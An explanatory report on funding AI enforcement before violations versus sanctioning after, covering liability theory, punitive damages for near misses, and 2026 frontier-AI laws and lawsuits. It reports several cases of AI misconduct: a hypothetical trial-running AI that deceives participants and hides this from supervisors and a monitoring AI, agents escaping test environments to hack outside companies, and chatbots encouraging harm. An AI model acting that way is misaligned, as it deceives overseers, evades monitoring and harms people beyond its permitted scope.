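# Enforcement Funded Before Violations and Sanctions After the Fact in Governing Frontier AI

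## What it means to enforce before or after a violation

Governments can enforce a safety rule before any violation or harm occurs by hiring inspectors, examining products, and requiring licences or insurance. Lawyers call this *ex ante* enforcement. Governments can also wait until a violation or an accident has happened and then impose a penalty or award damages, which is an *ex post* sanction. Most areas of law use both. Legislators are now working out what mixture suits the few companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence.

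### The developers and the conduct at issue

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, such as successive versions of OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) estimates that these models cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce, and that five to ten American firms produce them.

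A statute needs a sharper boundary than "most capable". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Its heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The governor signed the current version in March 2026 and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that a computing threshold can identify the dangerous models for long. They point out that OpenAI's small o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet almost certainly fell below the same threshold in an earlier Californian bill.

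An enforcer would want to prevent a developer from skipping or shortening its tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with making a biological weapon, or from guarding a model's weights poorly. (Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a thief who copies them has the model.) It would also want to stop the developer from releasing a model that its own tests showed to be dangerous, or from keeping quiet about an accident. New York addresses most of this by requiring a large developer to publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risks, securing weights and responding to incidents. The version of the law that the legislature passed in 2025 also barred a developer from deploying a model where that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", according to the law firm Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The 2026 version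 has no such ban. An official can spot a missing document from a desk, but judging whether a release was unreasonably risky takes people who understand the model.

### Some basic terms

Safe conduct costs a developer time and money, and much of the benefit goes to others. Economists study this kind of situation with the *public goods game*, in which each player gains by not contributing to something that benefits all. In one version, from Zhang, Li and colleagues' *The evolution of sanctioning institutions* (2015), a player may put one unit of money into a common fund, knowing that the experimenters will triple it and divide it among the other players. If everybody contributes, everybody gains two units, and if nobody does, nobody gains anything. Yet whatever the others do, a player who holds back ends up one unit better off. Such a player is a *free rider*. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation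 by Insurance Work?*, sees a similar problem in frontier AI, where one firm's safety research spills over to its rivals and one firm's disaster would damage the reputation of them all. (Trout works for an AI insurance company, and argues for a role for insurers.)

Players can punish free riders, but somebody has to pay for it. In *peer punishment*, individual players pay to fine free riders after seeing who did not contribute. In *pool punishment*, players pay into a fund for sanctions before knowing whether anyone will need punishing. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2011) compares this to paying towards a police force. Punishment is then itself a public good. Someone who obeys the rule but leaves others to pay for enforcing it is a *second-order free rider*, and punishing such people is *second-order punishment*.

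The other terms come from law and insurance. *Liability* is the legal duty to compensate people for harm. Under a negligence rule, this duty arises only if the injurer failed to take reasonable care. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) defines a firm as *judgment-proof* when it cannot pay in full the amount for which a court has found it liable. Damages beyond what the firm owns therefore do not make it more careful. *Moral hazard* is the weaker incentive to take care when someone else, usually an insurer, bears the loss.

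*Licensing* means that an activity may not begin without official permission, which the authority can refuse or withdraw. Malgieri and Pasquale (2024), in *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence*, favour it because it puts the burden of proof on the developer, whose high-risk system stays unlawful until the developer has shown that it meets the requirements. *Pre-deployment review*, in which a government or independent body examines a model before release, can be much weaker because the examiner may have no power to stop the release.

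### Three moments for the law to intervene

Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, sorts legal methods partly by when they operate. Before an act, the authorities can prevent it by fencing off a reservoir from polluters or refusing permission to run a nuclear plant. After the act but before any harm, they can impose an *act-based sanction*, which is a penalty for breaking a rule whether or not harm follows. For example, they can fine a hotel that lacks the required sprinklers even if no fire has broken out. After harm, they can impose a *harm-based sanction*, which is a penalty or award that only harm can trigger. Most liability law works this way, by making the injurer pay for the harm.

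Suppose a developer releases a model without running the biological-weapons tests that its published framework promised. A licensing authority, if one existed, could have refused permission for the release. A state attorney general could sue as soon as the omission was discovered, because both the *Cal. Business and Professions Code* (2026) and, from 2027, the New York Act penalise a large developer for failing to follow its own framework. A victim could sue only after somebody had used the model to hurt people.

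Shavell's scheme assumes a single act, such as firing a gun, and he notes that a fuller version would allow for several, such as brandishing the gun and then firing it. Frontier AI needs the fuller version because a company trains a model, uses it internally, releases it and continues to run it. A "pre-deployment" review therefore comes after training, and perhaps after months of internal use. New York's Act partly covers that gap by requiring large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another agreed schedule. Intervention after release can also be preventive. Malgieri and Pasquale discuss the Italian data protection authority's bans on the chatbots Replika and ChatGPT, which stopped further use of products that people already had. They think the bans were justified, but observe that many users were distressed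 at losing a service they had come to depend on. It is therefore clearer to specify whether a rule applies before training, before internal use or before release.

### Four questions inside one distinction

Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, divide measures into those that aim to prevent harm and those that respond to it. Licensing and pre-deployment testing go on the preventive side and incident reporting on the responsive side, while liability has elements of both, because the prospect of paying damages makes companies careful in advance. This is a reasonable way to sort laws by purpose. It does not tell a legislator what someone must pay for, or when. For that it helps to ask four things separately:

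- When does somebody commit the money for enforcement?
- What triggers the sanction?
- Who pays for the enforcer?
- Does anyone punish a refusal to pay?

It is easy to confuse when enforcement is paid for with when violators are punished. Zhang and colleagues observe that a county must pay its sheriff even if nobody commits a crime. The sheriff still makes arrests only after an offence. Pool punishment works the same way, with contributions collected in advance and fines imposed afterwards. The fund makes later sanctions possible, but it need not prevent violations directly. Having someone else carry out a punishment does not make it institutional. Zhang and colleagues count a victim who hires a gunman for revenge as a peer punisher, because an institution must exist, and cost money, before the offence.

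Liability is better described as a private decision to call on a publicly funded institution than as peer punishment. Shavell classes tort law, which deals with compensation for injuries, as private enforcement because nothing happens until an injured party sues. A lawsuit can look like peer punishment because that party pays a lawyer after the harm has occurred, much as the victim pays the gunman. But taxpayers were already paying the judge and the officials who seize a defendant's assets, even in the years when nobody sued an AI developer. They were also already paying the prosecutors who bring actions over broken rules. Liability generally lacks a budget for finding careless conduct before it hurts someone.

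The main candidates to pay are taxpayers, regulated firms and victims. Malgieri and Pasquale suggest that licence fees could support regulators who now struggle to keep up. New York charges developers without a licence. Large frontier developers pay proportionate shares of the operating costs of the state office that oversees them, under the section of the Act published as the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). California's law has no such charge, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The cost of complying with preventive rules is separate from the cost of enforcing them. Curl and Rozenshtein expect developers to bear the compliance cost at first and then pass it on to customers, while under after-the-fact remedies the victims bear the loss first and must try to recover it.

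The fourth question gets the least attention in legal writing, though the survival of pool punishment depends on the answer in Sigmund and colleagues' model. An institution can identify and pursue those who do not pay into a fund even when everyone is obeying the underlying rule. New York does this to a limited extent. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without paying its share. If it operates anyway, the office can levy a penalty "equal to the assessments owed", which DWT reads as recovery of the unpaid sum. The separate penalty of $1,000 a day applies to missing or false disclosure statements, and the Act's list of violations for which the attorney general may sue does not mention non-payment. If DWT's reading is right, a developer that withholds its share faces little financial risk beyond having to pay it late, so most of the pressure to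 pay must come from the ban on operating.

Taxes are a more familiar case of the same question. A company that refuses to help fund the courts is evading tax, and the state punishes the evasion under tax law.

### Pools for enforcement and pools for losses

A punishment pool pays for sanctions, while an *insurance pool*, a fund or group of insurers through which many firms share the cost of large losses, pays for compensation. Both collect money before anything has gone wrong, but they can have opposite effects on conduct. A punishment pool increases what a firm stands to lose by being careless, whereas insurance that only pays claims reduces it.

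An insurance pool works as a punishment pool only if it also monitors its members and can exclude the careless. According to Trout, an insurer can leave the insured firm to bear part of each loss, charge each firm according to its own risk, monitor behaviour, make cover conditional on particular safety practices, or refuse cover altogether. Shavell's theoretical analysis in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (2005) similarly finds that compulsory insurance tends to strengthen a firm's incentive to reduce risk when insurers can observe how much care it takes, and to weaken that incentive when they cannot. Compulsory insurance would therefore tend to weaken the incentive if insurers could not tell a thorough biological-weapons test from a perfunctory one. Exclusion also needs some legal backing, because a firm that can lawfully operate without insurance may choose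 to do so.

### Six cases compared

The table applies the four questions, along with the moment of intervention, to a typical version of each arrangement. Real ones vary.

| Case | Moment of intervention | When money for enforcement is committed | What triggers a sanction | Who pays the enforcer | Is refusing to pay punished? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence funded by fees | Before the act | Before any violation | Operating without a licence or breaching its conditions | Applicants and licence holders | Yes: no fee, no licence |
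| Voluntary pre-release testing | Before release | Before any violation | Nothing; the developer may release anyway | Taxpayers or the developer | No penalty for a developer that declines |
| Compulsory insurance | Before the act (proof of cover) and after harm (claims) | Before any violation, if the insurer spends on monitoring | Operating without cover; careless practice only if the insurer monitors | Insured firms, through premiums | Yes: no cover, no permission to operate |
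| Fine for breaking a transparency rule | After the act, with or without harm | Before, in the budgets of prosecutors and courts | A missing or false document | Taxpayers; in New York, large developers as well | Yes, through tax law; in New York, under the AI law too |
| Negligence suit | After harm | Before, for the court; afterwards, for the plaintiff's case | Harm that results from a lack of reasonable care | Taxpayers for the court; the plaintiff for its lawyers | Yes for taxes; no for a victim who chooses not to sue |
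| Rival firm's boycott | After the act, with or without harm | Afterwards | Whatever conduct the rival objects to | The rival, through lost business | Usually not |

New York's arrangement does not fit neatly into any one row. Regulated firms fund its oversight office, as they would a licensing authority, and a developer must file a statement and pay before it operates. But the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contact points, and the developer does not have to show in it that its model is safe. The arrangement is therefore closer to a register with a compulsory fee, and the Act relies on later fines to enforce its safety duties.

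Only the boycott comes close to pure peer punishment. A firm that stops doing business with a reckless competitor gives up income, and nobody has set money aside for this. Other firms can keep trading with the competitor and still benefit from any improvement the boycott brings. Until a firm misbehaves, nobody can tell which others would join a boycott. A public pledge would reveal some of their intentions, but a firm that makes one loses no income until it has to honour it.

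## How liability and fines deter, and where they fail

A court can take far more from a reckless developer than a boycotting rival can, and a developer that expects to lose in court has a reason to be careful long before anyone sues. Economists have a simple account of when this threat works and why it is weakest against the largest harms.

### When care is cheaper than the sanction

In general, a firm takes care when the expected sanction, meaning the probability of having to pay multiplied by the amount, exceeds the cost of care. Suppose the law requires a $10 million safety test, and the authorities have a one-in-four chance of finding out if a developer skips it. A $20 million fine would not deter a developer that cares only about money, because the expected fine is only $5 million. The fine must exceed $40 million before testing becomes the cheaper choice.

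Damages add another uncertainty, because the accident may never happen. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) sets out the standard model, in which a firm spends an amount *x* on care, and the probability of an accident, *p*(*x*), falls as *x* rises. An accident causes harm *h*. The total expected cost to society is *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, which is lowest when another dollar of care would reduce expected harm by exactly one dollar. Under *strict liability*, a firm must pay for any harm it causes, however careful it was. If it always pays *h*, its expected cost is also *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, so the level of care that minimizes the firm's cost also minimizes society's.

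A negligence rule can produce the same level of care if the court sets the standard correctly. The incentive is even sharper, because falling just short of the standard makes a firm liable for all of the harm instead of none of it. But victims bear the risk that remains after reasonable care. A developer that took such care over every model would pay nothing for the accidents that still happened, and would have no financial reason to release fewer models. Shavell describes this as a failure to control the level of activity, rather than the level of care. The failure matters more when the expected harm remaining after reasonable precautions is larger.

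Lawyers disagree about which liability rule suits AI. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, prefers strict liability. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that a duty of reasonable care only obliges developers to adopt established safety practices, while a developer that must pay for harm however careful it was gains from discovering better ones. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence because it takes more account of AI's benefits to people other than the developer. A firm that paid for all the harm and collected only some of the benefit might do too little useful work. Weil replies that governments can reward those benefits directly, through grants, prizes or tax credits, without excusing developers from the risks they create.

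### Correcting for the chance of escape

So far the firm has always paid for the harm it causes. In practice some injurers stay hidden, and some victims decide that a lawsuit would cost more than it is worth. Let *q* be the probability that a firm which has caused harm ends up paying, and let *D* be the amount it then pays. Suppose that a precaution costs *c* and lowers the probability of harm by *r*. Society gains from the precaution if

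*r* × *h* > *c*

but the firm gains from it only if

*r* × *q* × *D* > *c*

The two conditions coincide when *q* × *D* = *h*, so the court should divide the harm by the probability that the firm pays (*D* = *h*/*q*). If firms pay for only one in three accidents that each do $30 million of harm, each award should be $90 million.

*Punitive damages* are the part of an award that exceeds the harm. Shavell thinks they are justified against a firm that dumps toxic waste at night, because it will often escape liability, but not against a firm that causes harm in plain view. If the second firm is strictly liable, punitive damages would lead it to spend too much on precautions and cut back its activity too far. By this reasoning, a court should apply a large multiplier to damages when a model has quietly helped criminals steal passwords, and little or none when a model has openly shut down a hospital's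 computers.

### Four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation

Even when penalties are scaled by the right multiplier, regulation may work better than liability. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four factors that determine which is better: what the authorities and private parties each know about the risk, whether injurers can pay for the harm, whether anyone will sue them, and the administrative cost.

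The best argument for liability is that it requires the government to know less. A regulator that prescribes precautions must estimate what they cost and how much risk they remove. A court applying strict liability needs to establish only who caused the harm and how large it was, and leaves the firm to estimate the costs and benefits of precautions. AI developers know more about their models than officials do, and van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, expect a large gap in both information and technical skill.

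However, developers choose how much to find out about their models' risks, and Ramakrishnan warns that fear of lawsuits will discourage them from investigating and disclosing those risks. If a developer tests for a danger and finds it, a plaintiff can later show the results to a jury. The developer can avoid creating that evidence by not testing, although a plaintiff may be able to argue that a reasonable company would have tested. This is a serious problem because, as Weil accepts, nobody yet knows how to make highly capable systems reliably safe, so society needs the test results more than it needs the damages. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to make sure that developers investigate.

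A firm's ability to pay limits the compensation a court can get from it, but hardly limits a regulator, who can require the same precaution of a poor firm as of a rich one. A large AI developer can afford to compensate a business whose database its model deleted, but probably not the victims of a pandemic that its model helped someone start.

The chance of escaping a lawsuit also depends on the harm. Liability works well when victims know what happened to them and who did it. van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal a woman's bank login. She may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which model. Other harms are large in total but too small for any one victim to sue over, and some, such as election interference, are hard to translate into an injury that a court can compensate. Spectacular accidents would attract many plaintiffs, but they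 might still struggle to prove their case.

Liability appears cheaper to administer than inspection, because lawyers and judges do no work on the many models that never hurt anyone, while an inspectorate has to examine safe models along with dangerous ones. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, treats this difference as basic to the comparison. But the cases that do arise are expensive. Shavell's (2008) dictionary entry *Liability for Accidents* cites estimates that the liability system consumes a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. The cost of inspection also depends on how many parties must be checked. Checking millions of drivers would be very expensive, but if Ball and Ramakrishnan are right that five to ten American firms build frontier models, a fairly small staff could examine them all.

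Shavell concludes that societies have been broadly sensible in leaving ordinary accidents mostly to liability and directly regulating major hazards to health and the environment. Frontier AI produces both kinds of harm. The deleted database looks like an ordinary accident, while help with a biological weapon looks like the sort of hazard governments regulate. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) finds that using both liability and regulation is generally better than using only one.

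### A harm larger than the firm

An invented example shows how badly liability can fail when the harm exceeds what the injurer owns. A developer can spend $500 million on a precaution that removes a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The precaution prevents an expected harm of

0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

which is twice what it costs, so society would want the developer to take it. Now suppose that the courts could collect at most $100 billion from this developer, even by selling everything it had. Its expected liability is then only

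0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million

The developer comes out $400 million ahead by skipping the precaution, even if the victims would certainly sue and win.

A developer that is judgment-proof in this way loses the same $100 billion whether the judgment is for $1 trillion, $2 trillion or $10 trillion. The multiplier makes up for lawsuits that are never brought by increasing damages in those that are, so it depends on the defendant being able to pay the increased amount. If the developer also had an even chance of escaping liability, its expected liability would fall to $50 billion. The multiplier would then raise damages to $2 trillion, but the courts would still collect only $100 billion. At those odds, the multiplier works fully only for harms of up to $50 billion.

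Switching to negligence would not help much either. Shavell finds that a firm whose assets fall somewhat short of the harm may still take reasonable care, since reasonable care frees it from liability altogether. But this developer's assets cover only a tenth of the harm, and under either rule it would need $500 billion of collectable assets before the precaution paid for itself. Deterrence is weaker still if the developer expects a government rescue because, as Trout observes, the prospect of a bailout also limits what a firm stands to lose.

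Other instruments partly solve this problem. Prison may deter an executive whose company has nothing more to lose, and making a parent company or an investor liable brings more assets within reach, though perhaps less than a trillion dollars. In theory, the neatest solution is a tax equal to the expected harm. Shavell imagines a firm with $100,000 whose pollution has a 1% chance of doing $1 million of harm. The firm could afford a tax of $10,000 even though it could not pay for the full harm. Similarly, the AI developer could afford a $1 billion charge for omitting the precaution, and would spend $500 million on the precaution to avoid the charge.

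The tax has a problem too, because the government must estimate the 0.1% in advance. Weil doubts that the government could do this, since it is so hard to see how much any particular decision by an AI company contributes to the overall risk. *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (Shavell 2011) still gives the tax a supporting role, in a model where the state relies on liability as far as it can and adds a tax only to make up for injurers whom nobody sues.

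### The case for waiting

Still, there are good reasons to let courts deal with at least some harms after they occur. One is that an accident reveals facts nobody had before. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a company whose researchers ask a model to write a computer worm in a test. The worm escapes through a flaw in the company's containment measures and damages machines around the world. A court can find out which measure failed, what a better one would have cost, and whether the company had any warning. An official drafting a containment rule two years earlier would have had to guess at all three.

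Waiting until harm occurs before imposing sanctions also spares harmless conduct. A licensing authority delays every model it reviews, including harmless ones, which burdens developers and their customers. Under liability, a developer whose model does no harm needs no permission and pays no damages. It may still spend money on precautions, but it can choose the ones that suit its model.

Setting rules too early is also risky. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that preventive measures depend on predicting harm, which is difficult for a technology with so many uses, so the measures may be far too broad. Responding to actual harms lets governments learn and adjust. Weil expects even capable regulators to make some rules too strict and others too lax. He adds that developers would probably follow the most clearly worthwhile rules anyway if they expected to pay for accidents.

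van der Merwe and colleagues mention two further advantages. Courts in many states are harder for an industry to influence than a single agency, although companies have long lobbied legislatures to limit liability. Courts can also ask for more than the regulations do, since they usually treat compliance as necessary for avoiding liability but not as sufficient. Even so, these authors would choose regulation over liability if they could have only one. Weil would make liability the centrepiece and use other measures to fill the gaps.

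### Proof, delay and harm that nobody can undo

A court can use the facts an accident reveals only if a plaintiff can obtain them. Courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if the defendant more likely than not caused the loss. Suppose a terrorist used one of five equally popular models to plan an attack, and investigators cannot tell which. Each developer has a 20% chance of being responsible, so none pays. If the developers foresee this, the threat of damages gives them no reason to take care.

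In such cases, courts have sometimes imposed *proportional liability*, under which each of the five developers would pay a fifth of the damages. Shavell shows that this can restore the right incentives, but only if the court knows how likely each firm was to cause the harm. If courts use market share instead, a developer with an unusually safe model pays too much and a careless rival of the same size pays too little.

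Even when everyone knows which model the terrorist used, the developer can argue that the terrorist, not the company, caused the harm. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, American courts now tend to accept this defence only if the misuse was unforeseeable. Developers' public warnings about misuse would count against them. But foreseeability is flexible, and some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability for misuse that was entirely foreseeable. States could well reach different answers for AI.

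The plaintiff must usually show carelessness as well, and the company holds the evidence of it. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that AI development is so opaque that outsiders find it difficult or impossible to tell whether a developer's safety claims mean anything, and recommends that developers document how they manage risk. Ramakrishnan instead proposes changing the law so that, if a model behaves in a way that closely resembles a crime or an intentional wrong by a human, the plaintiff can take the case to a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. That would help someone whose savings an AI agent had stolen by hacking into a bank, but only if they could identify whose agent it was.

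Delay is another weakness. A claim can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment, and the parties settle most viable claims before then, so judges get few chances to say what reasonable care requires of an AI developer. A company might release several generations of models while a court was still considering the first. Weil answers that deterrence depends on what developers expect to pay, not on when they pay it. A legislature could announce the rules before the first case. This is a good partial answer, but it weakens the case for waiting, because the legislature would be writing rules before it saw the harm.

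Fast or irreversible harms are the hardest for an after-the-fact system to handle. Curl and Rozenshtein cite an attack on critical infrastructure and a fake video that spreads in the last days before an election. In principle, the threat of damages can deter irreversible harm as well as any other kind if the developer can pay and judges the risk correctly. When the threat fails, though, money cannot restore what the victims have lost. The argument for learning from accidents holds for small, frequent ones, such as faulty code, but not for a catastrophe that a society could survive at most once.

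### Punitive damages for near misses

A developer cannot pay for a trillion-dollar disaster once it has happened, but the same system might first cause a smaller harm that the developer can afford and that could easily have been much worse. Weil proposes that courts charge the developer at that point for the disaster it risked. The proposal first appeared in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and he was still presenting a version of it in February 2026, according to Harvard College's notice of a talk (2026).

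Weil gives the example of an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system has trouble finding volunteers, so it deceives or pressures people into taking part and hides this from its human supervisors and another AI system that is supposed to monitor it. The drug injures 100 participants and does $100,000 of harm to each, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. The jury also finds that using such a deceptive system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Each participant would therefore receive another $20 million in punitive damages, a hundredth of that amount.

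The developer owes the $2 billion only if a near miss occurs and somebody sues over it, so beforehand it expects to pay less than the full value of the risk. The developer with the $500 million precaution faces $100 million of expected liability for the catastrophe itself, so it will take the precaution only if near misses add at least $400 million more. If a court would award $1 billion in punitive damages for a near miss, equal to the expected harm, but nothing if the developer had taken the precaution, near misses would have to follow at least 40% of releases made without the precaution. If the court also divided the award by the probability of a near miss, it could take up to the developer's whole $100 billion, and a probability of 0.4% would be enough. With that correction, the proposal could be a strong deterrent, as long as near misses usually precede catastrophes.

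Such warnings may not occur. Weil acknowledges that his scheme works poorly if developers and their insurers can be confident that they won't, though he sees no strong reason to expect this. Developers might also remove the warnings and leave the danger. For instance, they could train a model out of the small deceptions that lead to lawsuits without making it more trustworthy when the stakes are high. In an online discussion, Weil agreed that liability could create strong incentives to do this. He proposes that courts award punitive damages only to the extent that the best ways of preventing the small harm would also have reduced the risk of the large one. That seems right in principle, but it gives the jury another very hard question to answer.

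The jury has to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. If it settles on 0.02% in the clinical trial case instead of 0.2%, the punitive damages fall from $2 billion to $200 million, and it is hard to see what evidence would show which figure is right. Weil responds that any policy on AI risk rests on such an estimate, and that a jury makes its estimate after seeing how the system failed, whereas a regulator has to decide earlier and with less evidence. This is partly convincing, but a regulator may not need such a precise figure. An official deciding whether to require the $500 million precaution only has to judge whether the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe is above 0.05%, the point at which the precaution is worth its cost.

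Punitive damages also face legal obstacles. American courts award them only for malice or recklessness, which would be hard to prove in most AI cases. Courts are also reluctant to let punitive damages greatly exceed ordinary ones, and in the clinical trial example the ratio is 200 to 1. Weil believes that state courts and legislatures could each relax the requirement of malice or recklessness. In the original paper he also considers paying part of the punitive damages into a fund for AI safety, which would reduce the windfall to plaintiffs.

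The proposal would probably make Ramakrishnan's problem worse. A developer that faces a $2 billion award over an accident that caused $10 million in harm has a strong incentive to settle quietly and not investigate how much worse the accident could have been. Yet near misses are among the most useful evidence for other developers and governments.

Some dangerous conduct creates no liability. Weil supposes that Meta publishes a model's weights and that Chinese companies learn enough from them to start catching up with the leaders. Under that pressure, OpenAI takes less care and releases a system that hurts people. The victims might sue OpenAI, but no court would hold Meta liable for speeding up the race. Weil concludes that the open release of models may need direct regulation.

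## Penalties and lawsuits AI developers face in 2026

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed laws that can penalise frontier AI developers for conduct that no victim could sue over. The European Union's power to fine is four months old, and two of the state laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Meanwhile, state attorneys general have sued OpenAI without waiting for the new laws.

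### What the new laws punish

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the model for the New York and Illinois laws. A large developer violates it by failing to publish or send a required document, misleading the public about catastrophic risk, failing to report a serious incident, or failing to follow its own safety framework. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it. New York's law covers the same four violations and sets a penalty of up to $3 million for each violation after the first. The governor of Illinois signed that state's law on 6 July 2026, according to Dougherty (2026). Its penalty amounts are the same as New York's.

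Legislators in California and New York started with larger penalties. California lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million before SB 53 passed, according to a State Assembly analysis. New York's 2026 amendment reduced the RAISE Act's penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

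In all three states, the penalty clause covers only large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still report serious incidents, but the clause sets no fine for failing to do so. Victims cannot sue over a breach of any of these laws, though they can still bring ordinary tort claims.

States enforce frameworks that developers write themselves, so a developer can be fined for breaking any specific promise it makes, and a cautious lawyer would advise promising less. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. There is still a reasonable case for this approach. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. In *Trust but Verify*,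 Ziosi and colleagues (2026) add that disclosure gives legislators evidence for better rules.

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, when the state's framework requirement also takes effect, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year and give it unredacted documents. The auditor reports any material departures from the law's requirements, and a redacted copy of the report goes to the attorney general. The developer may not make payment depend on the result, but it does choose the auditor, so an auditor that wants to be rehired has some reason to be lenient.

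The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents, regardless of what the providers have promised. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Article 101 of the Act allows fines for both negligent and intentional breaches, and for refusing the Commission access to a model.

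| Law | In force | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Who seeks or imposes the fine | Maximum fine | Outside check on compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | Attorney general, through a court | $1 million per violation | None required |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Attorney general, through a court | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | None required |
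| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | 1 January 2027; frameworks from 2028 | 72 hours | Attorney general, through a court | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Yearly audit from 2028 |
| EU, AI Act (general-purpose models) | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 | "Without undue delay" | European Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission may evaluate the model |

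### The first escapes from test environments

The first major test of these laws came from an accident before release, when OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California concluded the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

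The definition of a "critical safety incident" probably explains why. The New York and Illinois versions, which follow California's closely, include loss of control of a model only if it kills or injures someone. They also include harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage. A hack that injures nobody and does $20 million of damage fits neither description. It would count only if the model had also deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

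California's legislators amended the definition of a reportable incident so that some categories cover only incidents that actually cause harm, according to the California State Assembly analysis. A fine for failing to report therefore often depends on whether harm occurred, even though it appears to punish only the failure to report. Officials will not learn of many near misses, including those from which they could learn most. New York may be able to fix some of this, because the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* authorises the oversight office to consider further reporting requirements by regulation.

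In August 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and he served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI on 15 November. The department's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and of misleading the public. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state calls the company a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that unreasonably interferes with rights the whole community shares, such as public health or safety.

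The state went from investigation to lawsuit in three months, which is fast, but the hack was already public, so the state only had to find out how it happened. If a developer quietly skips a biological-weapons test, there is no hacked company to complain, and the state may not know there is anything to investigate.

According to a Bloomberg report of 4 December 2026, relayed by Reuters, the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI on similar facts as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) says some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing. Article 2 does exclude research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. If that argument succeeds,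 the Commission will be able to impose large fines over released models but none over laboratory accidents, even when they harm outsiders, as these did.

### Suits over deception and injury

Other cases concern ordinary users of ChatGPT. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, following Florida's suit in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". The company also faces more than a dozen private suits.

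Although people suffered harm in these cases, a state's deception claim is closer to an act-based sanction. Under California's unfair competition law, for instance, the attorney general must show that a company's statements were likely to mislead the public, but not that any particular customer relied on them or was hurt. Public nuisance is harder to prove because the state must show a substantial and unreasonable interference with a public right and connect the defendant's conduct to it.

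A bereaved family that sues has the most to prove. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August for negligence and for selling a defective product. They must show that a flaw in ChatGPT, or a lack of care by OpenAI, was a substantial factor in their son's death. OpenAI can point to other causes, and has argued that he misused the product.

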